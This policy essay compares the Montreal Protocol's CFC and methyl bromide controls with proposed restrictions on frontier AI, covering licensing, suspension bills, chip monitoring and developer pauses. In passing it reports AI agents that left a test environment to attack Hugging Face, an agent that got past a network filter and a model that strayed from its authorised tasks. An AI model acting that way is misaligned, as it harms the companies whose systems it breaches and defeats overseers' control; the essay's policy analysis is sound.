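Another explanation is that DuPont stood to profit from substitutes. It expected to sell them for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". But DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, so their existence does not explain why it waited until 1986.

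The threat of regulation explains the timing better. DuPont dropped its research when the threat faded in the early 1980s and changed its position when the threat returned. By 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. One of DuPont's environmental managers and the head of the industry lobby believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted. An international treaty would be slower and would also bind DuPont's European competitors, which had gained from the American aerosol restrictions.

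Maxwell and Briscoe argue that all three causes contributed, but conclude that economic interest was central, even though they had help from DuPont officials, who might have been expected to favour the scientific explanation. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and the prospect of selling substitutes gave DuPont a reason to shape the rules instead of only resisting them. DuPont expected to gain from the ban, unlike the small groups that organise against bans in Olson's account. The costs fell on millions of buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners, for whom the gas was a small part of the price.

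DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based products, or stopped cleaning them altogether, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent.

### How the treaty works

The protocol at first required only partial cuts. In London in 1990, its members replaced the target of a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995. Poorer countries had more time, but all CFC production for uses that release the gas was supposed to end by 2010.

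Trade limits gave countries a reason to join. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and, if it made CFCs, most of its foreign customers. A producer also had less to gain from moving its factory to a country without rules.

Poorer countries objected that rich ones consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs and had caused the problem. Consumption in poorer countries was growing quickly, so the treaty could have failed without them. In London the rich countries agreed to create a fund to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. They also promised easier access to the new technology but refused to make companies license it, which protected DuPont's expected profits.

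The protocol's members meet every year, and panels of experts advise them on the science and the alternatives. This lets them correct mistakes without negotiating a new treaty. For example, some substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the members later amended the protocol to control those too.

### How growers obtained exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills pests in soil before planting. It also destroys ozone, so the protocol's members agreed in 1997 to end most uses by 2005 in rich countries and by 2015 in poorer ones. Growers who had no workable alternative could ask for a "critical-use" exemption.

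A tomato grower in Florida who wanted a critical use exemption had to apply to the EPA well in advance, because each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The US government reviewed the applications and sent its request to the protocol's secretariat. A committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), one of the protocol's expert bodies, then checked whether any alternative was technically and economically feasible and whether existing stocks could meet the need. It could recommend all, part or none of the requested amount. The member countries then decided, and the EPA wrote a rule to carry out their decision.

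The United States obtained about 60 percent of the exemptions for 2005. The largest American amounts in an early list for that year, UNEP's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005*, were 2,865 tonnes for tomatoes, 1,834 for strawberries and 1,188 for melons, cucumbers and related crops. Pesticide Action Network complained in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that American consumption would rise in the year the ban took effect. The following table gives the approved amounts in tonnes. The amounts for 2025 come from the members' decision, and the rest come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

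| Year | Rich countries, total | United States | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 | 255 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 | 55 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

The last 2.85 tonnes were for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The province rejected the other soil fumigants because of worries about groundwater, and growing the plants without soil was expensive on a large scale. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reports that Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled this type of use in June 2025. No country submitted a request in 2026.

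The approved amounts understate early use, because growers could also buy methyl bromide that companies had stockpiled before the ban. American companies held 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. That was more than the entire US exemption for 2005, although the rules allowed exemptions only when stocks were insufficient. TEAP points out that private owners may not make their stocks available to growers who need them. By the end of 2014 the stockpile had shrunk to 158 tonnes, so use of old stock cannot explain why the exemptions stayed low afterwards.

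### Why these exemptions shrank

Each critical-use exemption covered a stated quantity and year. A grower who wanted more had to apply again, and the reviewers started from the amount last approved. Countries also had to plan how to end the use and avoid increasing it. The European AI Act's national security exclusion, by contrast, has no expiry date and no limit on how often a government may rely on it.

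Outside review also helped. The US government supported its growers' requests, but the expert committee that reviewed them had members from many countries, who had to disclose their interests. For 2005 the United States asked for 10,754 tonnes and received about a ninth less. The reduction was modest, so review alone would not have ended the exemptions.

Growers also found alternatives. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, golf courses and pistachios among the uses that dropped out as people switched. Each switch left fewer growers to lobby for exemptions and made it harder for the rest to claim that they could not switch. In poorer countries, users had replaced 91.5 percent of controlled uses by the 2015 deadline, largely through projects that the protocol's fund and other donors paid for.

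A second exemption for methyl bromide has hardly shrunk. Exporters and importers may use unlimited amounts to kill pests in traded goods, either for quarantine or as a routine treatment before shipment, and do not have to apply to the protocol's members each year. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half the total critical-use exemptions for 2005.

Quarantine is partly a harder problem, because a fumigant that misses a few insects can let a new pest into a country. But that risk does not justify the routine treatments. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), in slides for a meeting that July, estimated these at about 3,000 tonnes and found that virtually all of them had effective alternatives. The contrast suggests that having a substitute is not enough if users don't have to prove every year that they still need the banned product.

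### The CFC-11 violation

CFC-11 was mainly useful for making foam. According to official reports, its production was close to zero from 2006, but in May 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that somebody was probably still making it.

They could tell from the air because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. The atmosphere destroys a roughly known share of it each year, so emissions follow from a simple sum:

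emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount present

Suppose the air contains 1,000 tonnes of a gas, and 20 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 12 tonnes in a year, people must have released 8. If leaks from old refrigerators and foam account for 5 of these, the other 3 must have come from another source.

Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year with a margin of error of 5,000. They concluded that up to half of this increase might be a false signal caused by changes in the upper atmosphere. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to start releasing gas at twice the earlier rate.

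Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as it would if northern factories were releasing the gas faster than winds mixed it southwards. CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii also rose and fell with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013.

Monitoring stations closer to the source helped locate the emissions. CFC-11 levels spiked at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan when polluted air passed over, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that they used weather models to work out where that air had come from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*,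 traced a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from the large parts of the world that have no nearby station.

Investigators on the ground supplied evidence of which factories and industry were involved, which air measurements could not do. Soon after the 2018 paper, a campaign group found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, The Conversation (2019) reports, although local officials can have reasons to protect a banned business.

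Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. The speed of the fall suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, though nobody has published how much each factory closure contributed. The illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and equipment, which will leak for decades. Scientists still expect only a limited effect on the ozone layer if emissions stay down.

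Detection came about five years after the rise began and depended on stations that governments had kept running long after production officially ended. Detection does not always reveal the source of emissions. TEAP reports 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes of unexplained methyl bromide emissions a year in China.

### How much carries over to AI

Scholars disagree about how far other fields can copy the protocol. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends the protocol's mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, rewards and penalties for computer security. Some writers on AI safety would copy its measurable limits and ensure that a country would lose by leaving an AI treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the protocol's approach would work even for climate change, where restrictions impose concentrated costs on powerful industries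 and the benefits are spread widely. Jehn also finds its lessons hard to apply to the climate.

Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with a few companies developing the models, mostly on Nvidia's chips. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Canadian research centre, stresses that AI research has relatively low barriers to entry and has spread quickly around the world. This is a stronger objection to controlling research than to controlling the largest models, which need computing power that few organisations can afford. The greater difference is that chemicals get used up, so the owner of a leaking air conditioner has to buy more gas, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without its developer.

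The analogy works for AI bans that leave substitutes available, but not for those that don't. The US Treasury could switch to other coding tools when it gave up Claude, and OpenAI could offer Italians a changed version of ChatGPT. A ban on all models above a certain capability would leave no equivalent substitute, since customers are paying for the capability. Developers would have to sell weaker models, probably at lower prices, whereas DuPont expected to charge more for its new chemicals. A company with unusually good safeguards might still join campaigners in supporting a rule that its rivals would find harder to meet, the kind of alliance that Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

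The analogy between CFCs and AI is weakest on measurement. Illegal CFC-11 eventually escapes into the air, which anyone with the right instruments can sample without permission. A data centre gives off heat and draws electricity, but these do not reveal which model it is running or for whom. Bitcoin mining is a closer match for CFCs, since outsiders can measure its worldwide total. AI inspectors would need cooperation from the companies or access to their machines, and the methods for this are much less developed than air sampling.

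The protocol's history is more encouraging about whether governments can act before they agree on the harm. They signed it while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and they began with a 50 percent cut that they could tighten if the evidence grew stronger. An AI agreement could also start before everyone accepts the most serious warnings. However, ozone loss was a single physical quantity that every country could measure. AI developers and governments still disagree about which abilities are dangerous, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed, and new models soon make benchmarks obsolete.

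Countries that gave up CFCs also lost little by doing so, even if others kept them. Refrigerators worked almost as well with other gases, and CFCs gave armies no important advantage. Governments that expect frontier models to strengthen their economies and armed forces have much more reason to cheat on a ban or refuse to join one.

*Global Governance*, a collection of expert studies from Microsoft, which sells AI, suggests asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution it should copy. The critical-use exemption is a good function to borrow because it does not depend on sampling the air. A hospital that relied on a banned model could receive permission to use it for one year, with a fixed number of users. Each year, it would have to show an outside panel that no permitted model could do the same work. The procedure would have to be much faster than the one for methyl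 bromide, because a model would probably be several generations old after a three-year review.

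## What a longer restriction on frontier models would need

The June 2026 order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Members of Congress and outside researchers have proposed restrictions that could last for months or years, and some would cover every model above a certain capability. The proposals include requiring developers to get a licence before release, a power to suspend models already in use, and an international agreement that would also limit training.

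### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a new model until an authority approves it. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act comes close, but a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the restriction would lapse if the agency had too few staff to finish the review on time. The Montreal Protocol's critical-use exemptions had the opposite default, because a grower got no exemption without approval.

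Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a weaker condition in September 2025. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but it would not require them to pass the tests. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks and potentially modify themselves to escape control.

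*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require large developers to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. They would register by filing a statement about their owners and contacts and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement does not cover the model's safety, and the fine for not filing is only $10,000 a day.

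The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations rather than models. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one to assess its safeguards at least every six months. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend it.

### The power to suspend a model

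On 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The table compares this power with the one in the original FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

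| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Secretary of Commerce |
| Models covered | Built with over $100 million of computing, and offered to others by a company that earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million of damage or an AI system resisting shutdown | A present or impending risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
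| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order; then the courts |
| Exemptions | Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use; incidents during structured testing | Lawful federal activity; help that is already publicly available |
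| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |

Lieu and Moran acted in the week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes the attackers as experimental models that had left their test environment. The bill probably would not have covered them, because an experimental model has no customers or revenue, and OpenAI could argue that the attack began during structured testing. A court might answer that breaking into another company's computers is no longer a test. The Secretary could also widen the definitions, which the bill requires the department to update every year.

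The FRONTIER Act lets the government act before any damage occurs, but it makes a long suspension harder to maintain. To suspend a model for a full year, the Secretary would need a 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and three 90-day renewals, for a total of 405 days. With only two renewals, the suspension would end after 315 days.

Each renewal requires a new finding of imminent risk, which could become harder to justify over time because help in making a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's main defence in June, that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, would therefore be legally relevant. If an open-weight model offered the same help by the second renewal, the Secretary would have to rely on another ground, such as the restricted model escaping its developer's control.

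The fines may also be too small. A penalty of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, but under Becker's condition a company earning $100 million a day from a suspended model would still gain by defying the order, even if it were certain to be caught. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties and the Kill Switch Act's provision for the Attorney General to seek a court order are stronger deterrents for managers who want to avoid prison.

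The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably prevent another "is informed" letter on that ground, though the Commerce Department could still issue one by citing an ordinary export-control purpose, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence.

### A ban on superintelligence and an international agreement

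Both suspension powers apply to one developer at a time. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a general restriction, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down.

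How much this would forbid depends on whether the ban applies to models that meet any one criterion or only to those that meet all of them. If one is enough, the ban could cover products on sale today, because current models already speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. If a model must meet all of them, a developer could keep selling a very dangerous model that people could reliably switch off.

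An American law would not bind developers in other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty to cover them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring.

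Governments would enforce the limits at home, and the coalition would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. The draft restricts models earlier than the other proposals do, before anyone has trained them. Its main exemption is for AI that already exists, so a hospital could keep using its current model. The draft also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

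### The bills in December 2026

No proposal for a licence, suspension power or ban had become federal law by early December.

| Bill | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House since July; Lieu planned to push for it in the next Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November |
| American AI Security Act | Before two House committees in mid-November |
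| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Representative Ro Khanna planned to introduce it, according to reports in November |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

Khanna's bill would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place and would punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Any bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

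AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a restriction and everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

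### Open-weight models and a 12-month stop

Suppose the United States alone bars its companies for 12 months from releasing anything better than their best current model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the most capable models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

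The next table uses the four-month lag and measures capability in months of progress, with the best American model on the first day of the ban as zero. It assumes that foreign developers of open-weight models keep improving at the same speed, that American companies would also have done so without the ban, and that nobody abroad sells a better hosted model.

| Months since the ban began | Best American model on sale | Best foreign open-weight model | Best model without the ban |
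|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

On these assumptions, the public gets nothing new for four months. Foreign open-weight models then overtake every model American companies are allowed to sell, and are eight months ahead by the end of the year. If the lag is seven months, they overtake the American models in the seventh month and are five months ahead by the end of the year.

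The ban still has some effect after a year, because without it people would have a model four months ahead of the one they can download. But a ban by one country delays each new ability by only about that four-month lag, even if the ban lasts much longer. Those months may be valuable if defenders use them. For example, a software company with early access to a restricted model could fix its programs before attackers got an equally good one.

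The assumption about speed is the weakest. Some open-weight developers may use distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones, and a ban would leave them with no new models to copy. If their progress slowed by half, they would need eight months to catch up and would finish the year only two months ahead. A chip shortage could also slow them. But their governments might spend more once they saw a chance to lead.

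The lag is also an average from tests that may not reflect how useful a model is. A developer can train its model to do well on well-known benchmarks, which makes the lag look shorter than it is for ordinary work. The estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they may miss how far ahead companies are with unreleased models.

China's participation would do the most to make a restriction on frontier models last, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so an agreement would have to bind publishers before they upload a model.

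### Use inside the developer's own company

A ban on releasing a model leaves its developer free to use it internally. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and lines of code are a rough measure of research, but it indicates how useful a model can be to its developer before release.

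Suppose a company finishes a model in the second month of a year-long ban. It can use that model to write software and run experiments for a successor, and then use the successor in the same way. When the ban ends, the public might receive a model two generations ahead of the last one released. Officials and customers would have had no chance to learn from the model in between, and the company would have run both under its own rules.

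A suspension under the Kill Switch Act would probably also not cover a model that its developer never offers to anyone, because the Act applies to companies that offer a system to third parties. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use and development too. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Inspectors would also examine internal use at the largest developers, with access to records and staff.

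These duties would make officials more likely to learn that a dangerous model exists, but they still depend heavily on what its developer discloses. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because the reasons for their behavior are getting harder to understand.

Researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a workable ban on internal use would need an exemption for safety testing. But testing whether a model can improve its own code is almost the same experiment as trying to make it do so. To keep companies from using the exemption to get around the ban, a government could limit how much computing power they use for testing and forbid them to use the results in their next models.

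### What chip and data-centre monitoring could detect

Monitoring computing power is easiest for very large training runs. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If developers get 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 30,000 chips a little over three months. A site of that size needs its own large power supply and cooling system, which are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

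A lower limit requires much closer inspection. MIRI's draft bans training at 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would need about five years to reach. The draft would therefore require owners to declare any more powerful group of chips and submit it to monitoring. A group that small can fit in two servers in an ordinary office, so inspectors would depend on sales records, which would not cover chips that smugglers have already moved. If the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 were all H100s and one owner could gather them, they would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

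Inspectors could check where a chip is by measuring how quickly it answers a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, since otherwise a different machine could answer for it. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia said in November it would require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

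Knowing where a chip is does not show whether it is training a model or serving customers. Ordinary training needs constant traffic between chips, while serving customers can be done on many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with each other, so a device that measured network traffic might tell the two apart. Training by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the graded results, is harder to distinguish because much of the work is generating answers, which looks like serving customers.

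*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If these methods were combined, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But the paper found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break them. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reached much the same conclusion about hardware enforcement.

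Even a perfect count of operations would not measure capability. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what once took eight times as many. A government could lower the limit regularly, but it would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. MIRI's proposed ban on some research is meant to slow such improvements, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better method on paper.

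### Developers' pauses and appeals

Developers showed in 2026 that they could stop some of their own work quickly. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training that prepared its latest models for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. A month later an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

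These pauses followed incidents or warnings, and the companies alone decided what to stop and when to resume. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. That decision kept the model from customers but did not require OpenAI to stop using it internally.

Competition weakens companies' promises to pause development. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to rivals that continue, and the public may be no safer.

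In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

Amodei's other two steps require an agreement between rivals and a way to punish any company that breaks it. The White House Accord that both companies signed later that month contains no such penalty, and Trump called its approach "self-policing". An agreement between competitors to slow down might also violate antitrust law unless Congress or a regulator approved it. The calls for pacing are therefore evidence that developers would accept some restriction, but we can't infer from them how long the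 companies would tolerate one once it reduced their sales.

### Campaign money and voters

Part of the same industry paid to elect opponents of strict rules. The political fund Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. This division makes AI companies weaker than the united lobby in the simplest version of Olson's theory.

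Campaigners for a halt had far less money. AP reports that in early December a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to stop all frontier development. Its budget is at most a tenth of Leading the Future's first commitments.

Campaign spending did not keep AI from becoming an issue in the November elections. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. Many people object to data centres because of electricity prices or noise, so these results don't necessarily show support for a long ban on models. In a September poll reported by AP, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but respondents could say so without having to give anything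 up.

The industry did better in some less visible contests. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that a bill on frontier models was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

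Companies also want a federal law to replace the rules of 50 states. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, giving the industry something in return for accepting a power to suspend models. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was still unpublished on 29 November. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not accepted the changes, so the bill may gain Democratic votes but lose his support.

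### Colorado's repeal

A legislature can reverse an AI law before anyone has to obey it, as Colorado's did. In 2024 the state passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, which covered systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, but did not ban frontier models. Legislators postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced the law on 14 May that year.

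Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that companies no longer have a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination by their systems, to assess those systems each year or to report problems to the state's attorney general. The new law requires them to tell people when AI influences a decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and offer human review where this is commercially reasonable. A rejected job applicant may learn more about her own case, but the company has less obligation to look for a pattern affecting thousands of applicants.

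Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original law in April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. No court had ruled on the law when the legislature replaced it, so the lawsuit may have added to the pressure for repeal but did not force it. Under a court order that both sides agreed to, the attorney general cannot act on violations of the new law until 14 days after a ruling on a request that xAI has not yet filed. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, but the date when the state can start punishing violations is unknown.

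A long phase-in gives companies time to prepare and opponents time to organise before the public has seen any benefit from the law. A restriction on frontier models would be easier to defend if it took effect quickly and if repealing it required a recorded vote. Other states have kept lighter laws. According to a summary of a post by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, California has required safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, and New York's law begins a year later.

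### The case against a long restriction

Opponents argue that a long stop would deny people useful products. The magazine Reason compares AI with commercial drones, which it says the United States held back with years of approvals and paperwork. Supporters can reply that people would keep today's models and lose only the improvements. Under the earlier assumptions, a one-year restriction would lose four months of progress if one country acts and 12 months if all do. That loss could be large if a better model would have sped up the development of a drug. The argument for accepting it is that the restriction might prevent a disaster that nobody could undo. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the race to superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette".

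Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also told Reason that mandatory rules could create a "false baseline of safety". Companies would do only what the law required instead of competing to be safest. This could happen under a rule that only requires an off switch, but the objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's repeated outside assessments. The attack on Hugging Face happened when there was no federal baseline, so competition alone had not produced enough safety.

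The power to suspend models could be abused. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), two Cravath lawyers note concerns that a few officials already make such decisions and that their personalities matter too much. The risk is real, since Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to justify an order and letting it expire. The Kill Switch Act allows a company to go to court but sets no end date for orders.

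A release ban could concentrate power in companies as well. If only a developer's staff and a few government agencies can use the best models, they gain an advantage over everyone else, including smaller firms that defend their own networks. Restricting internal use or giving outside researchers supervised access would reduce that advantage, but either would require more inspection than any American law now provides.

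Trump and others who want American development to continue fear losing to foreign rivals, above all China. This objection gets stronger the longer the stop lasts. If open-weight models are four months behind, American companies could stop releasing better models for three months and still be ahead, even if nobody else joined them. After a 12-month stop, the models they could sell would be well behind, and American users would turn to Chinese models that no American official could suspend. American chip controls might slow China's progress, but a 12-month stop would be much easier to sustain if China accepted the same limit and both governments could verify compliance.
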